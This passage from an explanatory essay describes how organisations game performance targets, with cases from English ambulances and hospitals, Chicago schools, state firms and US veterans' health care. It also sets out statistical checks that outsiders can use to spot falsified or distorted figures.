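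Christopher Hood's "Gaming in Targetworld" (2006), a study of the British system, describes the ratchet effect and two other kinds of gaming. Output distortion means improving the measured figures at the expense of results that matter. Threshold effects arise when many organisations face the same minimum. Those below it have a reason to improve, but those above it gain nothing by doing better and may let their performance slip towards it. Threshold effects can also occur inside one organisation, as when schools concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. A common target low enough for the weakest to reach is easy for everybody else, so outsiders learn little about how well a strong hospital could have done from knowing that it met the target.

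The consequences of failing in public also push targets down. In October 2001, a year before she resigned as education secretary, Morris told a Commons committee that she would rather aim high and nearly reach her targets than aim low and have an easier time with MPs, according to Tes' *Hard to fault agreeable Estelle* (2001). By March 2003 she had changed her advice, warning Wright's committee that if failure brings derision or resignation, "politicians, being human beings, will set low targets". Tes' *'Slaughtered' by promises* reported her saying she had been "slaughtered" over the missed school targets and that this contributed to her departure.

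How much the tests contributed to her resignation is open to dispute. Garner reports that her aides denied she had resigned over them, although some thought they might have been the last straw, and that she had made her original promise to resign light-heartedly. In July 2003, Shaw and Thornton (2003) reported in *MPs take a shot at targets* that Wright's committee was preparing to call it absurd that she had felt forced out over the targets. Whatever her reasons, her resignation gave other ministers a clear reason to set lower targets, since few would have wanted to rely on a committee's sympathy afterwards.

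### State firms that negotiated their own targets

The clearest evidence of organisations arranging to succeed comes from state-owned companies in developing countries. From the mid-1980s, many governments signed performance contracts with these companies' managers, setting targets and sometimes offering bonuses. In *Enterprise Contracts*, Shirley (1996) compared performance before and after the contracts at 12 companies, all monopolies, in Ghana, India, Korea, Mexico, the Philippines and Senegal.

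The managers knew much more about their firms than the officials they negotiated with, who relied on the firms for information and had lower pay and status than the managers. Managers used this advantage to obtain easy targets. They also lobbied for many targets, over 40 in the Korean case, and for targets that kept changing, which made the results harder to follow. One Indian energy company could reach its target volume by using more inputs. Some Indian negotiations went on for so long that the parties set targets based on what the firm had already achieved, which good and poor firms alike were certain to meet.

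Shirley and Xu, in *Information, incentives, and commitment* (1997), concluded from the same 12 contracts that managers had manipulated the targets to make sure their performance was judged satisfactory. But only three of the firms showed a turnaround in total factor productivity, which measures output against all the labour, capital and other inputs used. Six continued on their earlier trend and three did substantially worse. An outsider who read only the scores against target could not have told these groups apart.

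The sample was small and not random, and soft targets were not the contracts' only problem. Governments also broke promises, for instance to make other state bodies pay their electricity bills. Nor did bad targets guarantee bad performance. Ghana's water company changed more than a third of its targets every year, yet it was one of the three whose productivity improved. But the study does establish that when managers help to set the targets and hold most of the information, an organisation can get a satisfactory score at almost any level of real performance.

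India continued to negotiate targets. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Analysis of Memoranda of Understanding between Administrative Ministries and CPSEs* (2017) describes an agreement in which a ministry and a state company jointly set targets before the financial year begins. That timing would prevent the worst of the abuses Shirley found, but managers would still have better information than the ministry. Comparing the company with its competitors can help reduce that advantage. Shirley also examined 20 contracts under which private managers ran state firms for a fee. Profitability and productivity both improved under 13 of them, ten of which were in competitive markets, where the government could see how other firms were doing. The private managers usually had money at stake as well, so the improvements cannot be attributed to competition alone.

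### The goal of 100 per cent proficiency

A target can also be so hard to meet that it reveals little about an organisation's performance. The US No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required states to bring all pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and maths by the end of the 2013–14 school year. Each state wrote its own tests, chose its own pass mark and set intermediate goals that rose towards 100 per cent. A school had to reach these goals overall and for each sizeable group of pupils, including those with disabilities and those still learning English.

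At first the goals could distinguish weak schools from others. If a state asked for 40 per cent of pupils to be proficient, a school with 25 per cent missed a goal that its neighbours might have met. As the goals rose, good schools began to miss them too. In March 2011 the education secretary, Arne Duncan, warned Congress that 82 per cent of schools might miss that year's goals. About half did, which was still far too many for outsiders to tell from a failing label which schools most needed help. From 2012 the federal government released most states from the deadline, and Congress replaced the law in 2015.

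Bayes' rule shows why missing the target was weak evidence about a school. Suppose that by 2014 a good school had a 2 per cent chance of getting every pupil to the standard and a poor school had a 0.5 per cent chance. Their chances of missing would be 98 and 99.5 per cent, so a reader who began at even odds that a school was good would still be at almost exactly even odds after it missed. The rare success would in principle be strong evidence that a school was good, but a state could make success easier by lowering its pass mark, so the reader would first have to check how hard the test was.

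Supporters of the goal could fairly argue that any lower figure would have implied that some children's failure was acceptable, and no legislator wanted to say which children. That is a good reason to declare an aim of 100 per cent, but not to judge schools by whether they reach it. The Act itself contained a more informative test, called "safe harbor". A group of pupils that missed the year's goal could still count as making progress if the share below proficient had fallen by a tenth since the year before and the group met certain other conditions. For example, a school that cut that share from 60 to 54 per cent could pass.

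### Scoring stretch goals

A stretch goal is a target that an organisation sets knowing it will probably fall short, in the hope that people will achieve more by trying for it. The English school targets are a fair example of the benefit. Wright told the Commons that primary schools would not have improved in the way they did without central targets. Garner reports that David Hart, who led the head teachers' association, said people considered the 2002 results a failure only because of the target. If the government had promised 70 per cent in maths instead of 75, the same 73 per cent would have been seen as a success.

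A reader who only counts targets met and missed will therefore reward timid organisations and punish ambitious ones. It is better to work out how much of the promised improvement arrived:

share achieved = (outturn − baseline) / (target − baseline)

For maths this share is (73 − 62)/(75 − 62), or 11 of the 13 points, about 85 per cent. The size of the gain has to be reported with the share, since a department that promised one point and delivered it would score 100 per cent. The last two points may also have been harder to gain than the first eleven, for the reason Barber gave, so the first eleven probably took less than 85 per cent of the work needed to reach the target. The calculation does not show that the government's programmes caused the gain.

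An organisation that misses an ordinary target can claim afterwards that it was only a stretch goal. Readers should therefore give credit for ambition only if the organisation labelled the goal as a stretch when it published it, preferably with a stated chance of success. A missed goal that was labelled this way should count as neither a broken promise nor a target met, and should be left out of any percentage of targets met.

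The best arrangement is to publish two targets, one that the organisation commits to reaching and one that it hopes to reach. The church might commit to £15,000 and hope for £20,000. If it then raised £19,000, it would have kept its commitment and raised £8,000 of the £9,000 above the existing trend needed to reach the higher target. If it raised only £12,000, it could not excuse the result by saying that it had aimed high.

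## Check that the reported figures are true

Even a demanding and clearly worded target is no use to outsiders if the reported result is false. Organisations usually collect the figures on their own performance, and outsiders can rarely see the underlying records. But they can still check the published data for signs that the figures are false and compare the result with other sources. The signs to look for depend on how the figure might have gone wrong.

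### Four kinds of wrong figure

Honest errors come from badly set clocks, careless typing and misunderstood instructions. They can make a result look better or worse, and they should not cluster around a target. At one English ambulance service, unusually many recorded response times fell on each whole minute. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, attribute this to poor recording systems, because staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute.

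A changed definition usually makes a figure jump on the date of the change. English ambulance services used to measure response times from when staff had taken the details of a call. A government review in 2005 moved the start to when the call reached the control room, so the same response would be recorded as slower. An outsider who sees a sudden jump should compare the definitions before and after it, and ask for one year's results under both.

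Reclassification moves a case into a category where it harms the result less. One English target gave hospitals 12 hours to admit emergency patients to a bed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how staff responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. An outsider may notice one category shrinking as a neighbouring one grows, or similar organisations classifying the same kinds of case very differently. For example, some ambulance trusts classed fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls as potentially life-threatening, while others classed more than 50 per cent.

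Falsification means altering or inventing records. Someone who alters records to meet a target has most reason to choose cases that only just missed it, since a small change is enough and attracts little attention. As a result, too many cases just meet the target and too few just miss it. Invented records may be too similar to each other or conflict with records that somebody else keeps.

Reported figures can be wrong because of honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited health spending in England, made spot checks on waiting-list figures at 41 hospital trusts. It found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. A year earlier the National Audit Office had reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff involved were juniors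 following an incorrect procedure, while others appeared to have manipulated the figures on purpose. Five of the nine cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of potentially immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. Few came close until the government made the target part of their star ratings in 2002. Three of 32 trusts met it in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05.

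Bevan and Hood compared results like these before and after the star ratings began, then collected evidence about the figures from inspectors, auditors and patient surveys. They had to rely on this scattered evidence because nobody systematically audited the data, even though much of it came from the organisations being rated. They called this gap the "audit hole" and suspected that ministers preferred not to investigate it.

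The best evidence came from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate. Its inspectors discovered that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then counted how many calls every service in England had recorded at each response time. Where staff had left the times alone, the number of calls fell unevenly but gradually as the times grew longer. At other services, the number dropped suddenly just after eight minutes, and at one it spiked sharply at eight minutes. The inspectors concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

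### A test for pile-ups

Anyone who can get the number of cases at each value, not just the percentage that met the target, can make a similar check. The invented figures below show calls to an ambulance service with an eight-minute target.

| Response time | Calls predicted by a smooth curve | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 minutes | 800 | 810 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 750 | 1,100 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 700 | 350 |
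| 9 to 10 minutes | 650 | 640 |

To make the prediction, the reader fits a smooth curve to the numbers well away from the cutoff on both sides and extends it across the gap. Here the service recorded 350 more calls than predicted in the minute before the cutoff and 350 fewer in the minute after it. Because the excess matches the shortfall, about 350 calls have probably moved from after the cutoff to before it. An excess without a matching shortfall would suggest that the extra calls came from elsewhere, perhaps another category.

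Chance could hardly explain a gap this large. If calls are independent, a count expected to be 700 will typically vary by about the square root of 700, or 26. The shortfall is more than 13 times that. Rounding could explain the gap, which a reader can test by checking whether similar spikes appear at six, seven and nine minutes, where there is no target to meet.

Misrecording a small number of cases can decide whether a service meets its target. Suppose a service answered 10,000 calls and reported reaching 7,600 of them, or 76 per cent, within eight minutes. If 350 of those calls were in fact reached later, the true figure would be 72.5 per cent and the service would have missed its target.

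The inspectors tested for a break by fitting a line to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, using it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and comparing that with the actual number. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number lay outside the range that should contain 95 per cent of results. This is a reasonable way to detect a break but a poor way to measure its size, because if staff have moved calls into the minute before the cutoff, a line fitted to that minute will predict too many calls for the next one. In the invented example, the line would start from 1,100 calls instead of 750, and the result would greatly overstate the number moved.

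A pile-up of results just inside a target does not prove falsification, because staff may have changed what they did instead of what they wrote down. Ambulance crews that would have taken eight and a half minutes may have hurried and arrived in under eight. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that services sent several vehicles to the same emergency call to be sure of meeting the target, and stood down one in four before arrival. This was wasteful, but the recorded times could have been accurate.

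If crews are really hurrying to meet the eight-minute limit, the extra calls should be spread over the last minute or two before it, because crews can't control their arrival to the second. A spike at exactly eight minutes suggests that someone edited the times. To settle the question, an investigator needs a second record of the same calls that the person entering the times could not alter, such as the vehicle's satellite tracking log. The control room's computer may also have kept the original times and any later changes.

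Auditors with access to the records eventually confirmed that staff had altered times. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the health service's counter-fraud team, the Department of Health reported that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the time achieved. Adjusting for the six trusts lowered the national figure for that year. A year later the Audit Commission reported that control room staff at the former Wiltshire ambulance trust had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

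Even so, most of the improvement in England was probably real. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while some trusts had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled that trusts differed in when they started the clock and which calls they put in category A. A pile-up test would probably miss both differences. For example, if a service starts every clock 30 seconds late, all its recorded times become shorter and the curve stays smooth.

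### Hospital returns and patients' accounts

English hospitals had a similar target of dealing with emergency department patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that, according to National Audit Office figures, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. A study of recorded waits found a peak at four hours, but a much smaller one than in the ambulance data. The peak is also weaker evidence of false records, because staff have more control over when a patient leaves than over when an ambulance arrives, and can deal with a patient next if the deadline is close.

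Patient surveys are a useful check on hospitals' reported figures because the hospitals do not supply the answers. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. Two years earlier, 139 of 158 hospital trusts had officially reached 90 per cent, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed reported spending less than four hours there.

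Falsified records may explain only part of the gap of 19 percentage points between hospitals' figures and patients' answers in 2004–05, or none of it. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and those with bad experiences may be more likely to reply. The two sources may also have measured different things. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A patient would count that time, but the hospital did not. Doctors also told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when performance was measured. The figures for that period could be correct but misleading about the rest of the year.

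The change in the survey results is easier to interpret than their level, because patients' memories probably did not get much better or worse in two years. The share reporting a stay of under four hours rose by eight percentage points, which suggests that stays did become shorter, though not necessarily that patients benefited. The best way to explain the remaining gap would be to compare a sample of patients' arrival and departure times in the hospital's system with the ambulance crews' logs and the doctors' notes.

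### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the city's annual reading and maths tests from 1993 to 2000, and combined two signs of cheating.

One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year. Pupils keep at least some of what a good teacher has taught them, but they gain no knowledge from an altered answer sheet. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against those of other classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

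score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class ranked in the middle both years would score 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. A class ranked at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year would score 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of correct answers for half the class, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the test, whether the matches were concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

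Suspicious answers and large swings in scores can each occur in an honest classroom, and in ordinary classes the two were largely unrelated. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large swings rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classes to predict how many would show both signs by coincidence, and treated the excess as cheating. As in the pile-up test, the prediction comes from a part of the data that few cheats are likely to have affected.

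Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. With different cutoffs for what counted as suspicious, the estimate ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, because their method misses moderate cheating. When they simulated such cheating by changing three answers in a row on the real answer sheets of a quarter of a class, the method detected only 4 per cent of cases. But it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated classes in which an excellent teacher had helped half the pupils to answer six more questions correctly.

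In spring 2002 the school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. These are the average results, in points on the test's standard scale:

| Classrooms | Reading: gain since 2001 | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain since 2001 | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
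| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |

On the retest, the suspected classes lost more than half of their reading gain, while the others kept theirs. Scores in randomly chosen classes fell by only 2.3 points, so the retest was not much harder. The retest gave the district a second source, which the ambulance inspectors lacked when they first saw the spikes. The district used the results to start disciplinary action against a number of staff.

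Cheating also increased where there was more pressure to raise scores. From 1996 the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national standard in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils who scored below a minimum. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Outsiders should therefore first check the figures of organisations close to a threshold that carries a penalty, especially where the people who could be penalised also handle the records.

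### The waits that Veterans Affairs did not count

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest health systems, which treats former members of the armed forces. In 2011 it aimed to see patients within 14 days of the date they or their doctors wanted. It reported doing so for 94 per cent of primary care appointments and 95 per cent of specialist ones.

These figures depended on what clerks entered as the "desired date". Suppose a veteran asks to be seen on 1 March and the first free appointment is on 20 April. The recorded wait is 50 days if the clerk enters 1 March, but zero if the clerk finds the free appointment first and enters 20 April. GAO's *VA Health Care* (2012) reported that some clerks had recorded the date incorrectly, including three who changed it to fit the appointments available. GAO's staff had visited only 23 clinics, so they could not say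 how common this was nationally, but they concluded that the reported waits were unreliable.

The scandal broke in 2014, after people had contacted the hotline of the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, about the hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. The inspector general's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compared reported waits with the records for a statistical sample of 226 new patients' first primary care appointments there. The reported waits averaged 24 days, but the records showed an average of 115. According to the official data, 43 per cent of these patients had waited more than 14 days, but the true share was about 84 per cent. At least a quarter had received some care in the meantime, for example in the emergency room.

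Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official waiting list. The VA did not start counting a wait until staff had made an appointment or put the patient on the list, so these waits were missing from the figures. One internal report named 1,138 new patients who had been waiting an average of 200 days, and only 53 of them were on the list. Staff had also destroyed printed requests from callers after dealing with them, so the investigators could not check whether those callers had been offered an appointment. Managers in Phoenix cited the understated waits in their performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay rises.

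No analysis of the published waits, including a test for pile-ups, could have revealed the 1,700 missing patients, because the waits covered only recorded cases. To find people missing from a list, an investigator needs another list that should contain the same people. In Phoenix, investigators used the record of newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment. Outsiders could not see that record, but they could have compared the number of new enrolments with the number of first appointments if the VA had published both for each hospital.

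They could also have read the audits. The inspector general had issued 18 public reports on scheduling and waiting times since 2005. In December 2007 it described problems with the integrity of the waiting-time data, based on an audit of 1,104 appointments (VA Office of Inspector General, 2007). GAO's warning came 17 months before the Phoenix report. Meanwhile, patients and journalists kept complaining of long waits, which was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 95 per cent.

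In 2017 the VA launched a website where veterans could look up average waits in their area. Health Data Management's *GAO calls into question reliability of VA wait-time data* reported that the head of GAO's health care team said at a later House committee hearing that she was still concerned the VA had not done enough to make the data reliable.

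## Find out whether the work improved or only the measured part

Accurate figures can still hide harm to work that the target leaves out, as happened at the Bristol eye services. An outsider who trusts the figures therefore still has to find out whether staff achieved more overall or only moved their effort to the work that was measured.

### How a reward moves effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of this problem. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both could be right, because rewarding one of several tasks encourages people to work harder and also changes how they divide their attention.

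Suppose a teacher spends 40 hours a week teaching arithmetic, which the school tests, and essay writing, which it doesn't. In each subject, the first hour produces about 40 points of learning and each further hour about one point less than the hour before, so h hours produce 40h − h²/2 points. The teacher values a point in either subject at £1, so without a bonus she divides her time equally. If the school pays her £20 for each hour of arithmetic, she moves hours from writing to arithmetic until the last hour of writing produces learning she values at £20 more than that from the last hour of arithmetic. She then teaches 30 hours of arithmetic and 10 of writing.

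| Bonus per hour of arithmetic | Hours: arithmetic | Hours: writing | Points: arithmetic | Points: writing | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| £20 | 30 | 10 | 750 | 350 | 1,100 |
| £40 | 40 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| £20, and she works 8 extra hours | 34 | 14 | 782 | 462 | 1,244 |

All of the bonuses improve arithmetic. If the teacher's week stays at 40 hours, total learning falls, and the £40 bonus ends writing lessons. But if she also works eight more hours because of the £20 bonus, her pupils learn less writing but more in total. Parents who saw only the arithmetic results would see a large improvement in both cases.

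Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. When the measure is perfectly accurate, their formula amounts to:

best reward = value of one more measured hour − (value of one unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours lost)

In a fixed week, each extra hour spent on arithmetic leaves one hour less for writing. When time is split equally, an extra hour of either is worth the same, so the best bonus for arithmetic is zero. If an extra hour of arithmetic took only half an hour from writing, some bonus would be worth paying. When doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be higher still, because it improves both.

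Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a flat wage can be best even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. A homeowner could easily put a penalty for lateness into a builder's contract, but such clauses are surprisingly rare. The homeowner also wants courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract. In the model, a builder who does not mind how he divides his time will do some of everything for a flat fee, but will give all his attention to speed if only speed is rewarded. Commercial building contracts do often include penalties for lateness. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check the quality as well as the date.

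The model helps outsiders decide which targets most need checking. Staff are most likely to shift effort towards measured work when they also do the unmeasured work and the organisation has no extra money or time to do more of both. How much is lost in practice depends on the case.

### Chicago pupils near the pass mark

A target can lead an organisation to neglect certain people rather than certain tasks. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a school's count of proficient pupils rose only when a pupil crossed the pass mark, so the school gained most from helping pupils just below it.

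Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied test scores in Chicago after the law came in and after the city introduced similar rules in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the ability range but not among the weakest. The evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed.

Neal and Schanzenbach compared results across grades and years in which the pass mark was harder or easier to reach, and concluded that the choice of standard determined which pupils got teachers' time. The differences in results are evidence against other explanations for why the weakest pupils didn't gain, such as their teachers not knowing how to help them. Accounts from teachers also support the conclusion. Neal and Schanzenbach cite a press quote from a teacher whose school told staff to cross off the pupils who would never pass, and then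 those who would pass if they took the test the next day.

Their evidence on teachers' time is indirect, since they measured pupils' scores rather than teachers' hours. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating rose in Chicago's low-achieving classes after 1996, so it may also have inflated some of the scores from that period. But cheating would not easily explain why the weakest pupils showed no gain.

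Outsiders should ask for more than the pass rate. If a school also publishes the scores of pupils a tenth, half and nine tenths of the way up the ability range, parents can see whether pupils at all three levels improved.

### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

English hospitals came under even stronger pressure to cut waiting times, and critics expected similar damage. From 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency admission, which fell by three months a year from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. It published each hospital's performance, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Managers of successful hospitals gained more freedom to run them and could keep certain surpluses.

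Scotland, which had taken control of its own health service in 1999, did not adopt this regime. It kept a 12-month guarantee and did not publish waits for individual hospitals. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used it to estimate what would have happened in England without the regime. They compared the two years before the change with the four years from April 2000, leaving out the year of transition. The method, known as difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

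effect = change in England − change in Scotland

The regime cut the mean wait by an estimated 13 days. The longest waits fell much more. The 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days relative to Scotland, while the 10th and 25th percentiles rose by about a day. The estimated reductions were slightly larger after controlling for health spending, staffing and medical need.

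These estimates depend heavily on Scotland. The study's regression results imply that the 90th percentile wait fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland. Most of the 55-day effect therefore assumes that English waits would have risen as Scotland's did. If they would have stayed level without the targets, the effect was less than half as large.

There are good reasons to think English waits would have worsened without the targets. Waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime. Before 2000, trends in England and Scotland had been similar, apart from some early improvement in the longest English waits. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with each other. For each quarter, they calculated the share of patients on a hospital's waiting list who would exceed the limit unless treated in time. When that share rose by one percentage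 point, the hospital admitted just under 1 per cent more patients. A general difference between England and Scotland could not easily explain this.

They then looked for harm in work that the targets did not cover. Emergency admissions did not fall relative to Scotland, as they might have if hospitals had neglected emergency patients. Hospitals also did not send non-emergency patients home sooner to free beds. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not shortened waits by treating fewer people.

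Deaths in England within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average rate of 1.7 per cent. Among emergency patients with heart attacks, they fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8 per cent. The improvement may have had causes other than the targets, because within England deaths neither rose nor fell where hospitals were under more pressure to meet the limit. But the results are evidence against the fear that hospitals met the targets by giving dangerously worse care to the patients they admitted.

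Some patients may still have lost out. For each extra percentage point of pressure, hospitals suspended about 2 per cent more patients from the waiting list and removed nearly 3 per cent more. A suspended patient's waiting time stopped counting towards the target. Some suspensions and removals were proper, since patients may be too ill for surgery or have been treated elsewhere. But a patient wrongly removed from the list might never have reached hospital, and the figures on waits and deaths cover only people who did. Propper and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

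The evidence on patients with shorter waits is also mixed. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a briefing on later research by Bevan and Wilson, reports that hospitals concentrated each year on clearing the longest waits at the expense of people who had waited much less. Propper and colleagues, however, found no convincing sign that hospitals changed the order in which they treated patients. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell in England relative to Scotland, but the countries had begun to diverge before the targets, so the comparison can't show whether the targets caused the fall.

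They offer three possible reasons why the targets did so little visible damage. Staff already agreed that long waits were a problem, hospitals knew years in advance how the limit would fall, and the government was spending more on health. The extra money also matters in the multitask model, because hospitals can use it to pay for more hours, so staff don't have to take time from other work.

### Deaths and the four-hour target

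The four-hour target for emergency departments raises the same problem in a more dangerous setting. The target was to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours, and a doctor hurrying to do so might miss something serious. But Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the target reduced deaths among affected patients by 14 per cent.

Gruber and colleagues could not repeat the Scottish comparison, because the target applied to every English emergency department and there were no systematic records of waits from before it began. Instead, they used the pile-up at four hours in records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. As in the pile-up test for ambulance times, they compared the records with a smooth curve. They based the curve on patients who left within three hours or after more than six hours and 40 minutes, assuming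 that the target had not affected these patients. In the 2019 version of their paper, they reported that hospitals had shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by an average of 59 minutes for patients moved across the limit.

Estimating the effect on deaths was harder, since patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them to before four hours would raise the death rate in that group even if the target harmed nobody. Suppose that three quarters of the patients who left between three and four hours would have done so anyway, with a death rate of 2 per cent, and that the target moved the other quarter, whose death rate without it would have been 4 per cent. The expected rate for the whole group is then:

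(0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) = 2.5 per cent

If the actual rate was 2.1 per cent, the target reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the real estimate was also a fall of about 0.4 points in deaths within 30 days. A year after the visit, the death rate was only 3 per cent below the expected rate, partly because more patients had by then died of other causes or of the same illness.

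The calculation assumes that the patients doctors hurried were typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthiest, the target would appear to save lives when it had only changed who left early. Gruber and colleagues checked this by comparing facts about the patients that doctors could not alter. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who had arrived by ambulance, but the hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women and had somewhat worse medical histories. Their worse health would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small.

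The target also led to some wasteful admissions. Their 2018 version estimates that the share of patients admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12 per cent more than expected. These extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, which suggests that many were made to end the measured wait. They added about $126 per patient to what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care. Bevan and Hood would recognise this as hitting the target and missing the point, but the target also seems to have saved lives.

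Shorter waits seem more likely than the extra admissions to have saved those lives. Deaths fell most among patients with the most serious conditions. The target had shortened these patients' waits the most but had not made them more likely to be admitted. The number of extra admissions also varied with how crowded wards were, but the effect on deaths did not. These comparisons do not prove cause, according to a column about the study on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss their research.

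False records are another possible explanation for the pile-up. Gruber and colleagues thought this unlikely because admissions, costs and deaths also changed at four hours, and because many hospitals paid large fines for narrowly missing the target when a few false entries would have let them meet it. This is persuasive evidence against false records as the main explanation, though it doesn't show that every record was correct.

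Their estimate that the target cut deaths by 14 per cent applies only to patients who left between three and four hours after arriving. It compares deaths with and without the four-hour limit, assuming the same staffing, equipment and funding. Hospitals also reorganised their emergency departments and installed computer systems to track waits when the target came in, but the study does not measure what those changes achieved or cost.

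### The effect of publishing results

The English hospital targets came with published results and a threat to managers' jobs, so the comparison with Scotland cannot show which of these mattered. Two comparisons with Wales help to separate them:

| Comparison | What both places had | What England had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, England and Scotland | A maximum wait | A tighter limit each year, published results for each hospital, and sanctions |
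| Hospitals, England and Wales | Similar waiting targets | Public star ratings and sanctions |
| Schools, England and Wales after 2001 | The same main exams at 16 | Published performance tables for schools |

The school comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of publication. Wales stopped publishing school performance tables in 2001, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth, in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. They found that ending the tables markedly reduced the effectiveness of Welsh schools relative to English ones. Teaching Times' *Impact Of School Performance Information On Pupil Progress* put the difference at two GCSE grades for an average pupil. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, which fits the idea that publication works mainly by embarrassing schools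 with poor results.

Publication therefore seems to change how organisations behave, even when the figures carry no formal penalty. But the outcome in this study was exam results, which the tables also used to rank schools. English schools may have taught their pupils more, or they may have concentrated on exam technique and on subjects in which pupils could get better grades. By the multitask argument, a better check would be results from a test that did not count towards the tables.

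Other changes could have opened the gap. Wales had just gained control over its schools, and any other policy that began to harm Welsh results around 2001 could have produced the same gap as ending the tables. The finding about top schools makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a change in funding or teaching could also affect weaker schools most.

*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares hospitals in England and Wales. Until 2001 the two countries had similar waiting-list policies, hospital organisation and resources. After that, the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. Bevan and Hood reported that waits fell in England while they grew in Wales, which suggests that targets do much less without consequences. But publication was only one of the consequences in England, and managers who feared being sacked might have acted the same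 way if the ratings had been secret.

The Welsh comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of sanctions. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, people in Wales believed that failing hospitals would receive extra money. If managers shared that belief, England's penalties were being compared with a reward for failure, and would have looked less effective beside a system that neither punished nor rewarded it. The LSE page describes the influence of Bevan's research, and Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings. But it also reports that Scotland later caught up with England after strengthening accountability against its own targets, which is useful evidence from a second country.

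Bevan and Wilson used both the school and the hospital evidence to argue that naming and shaming works. There is fairly good evidence that public pressure improves the published figure. The evidence is weaker on whether the rest of the work improves too, because only some of these studies examined anything other than that figure.

### Checking a result that nobody rewards

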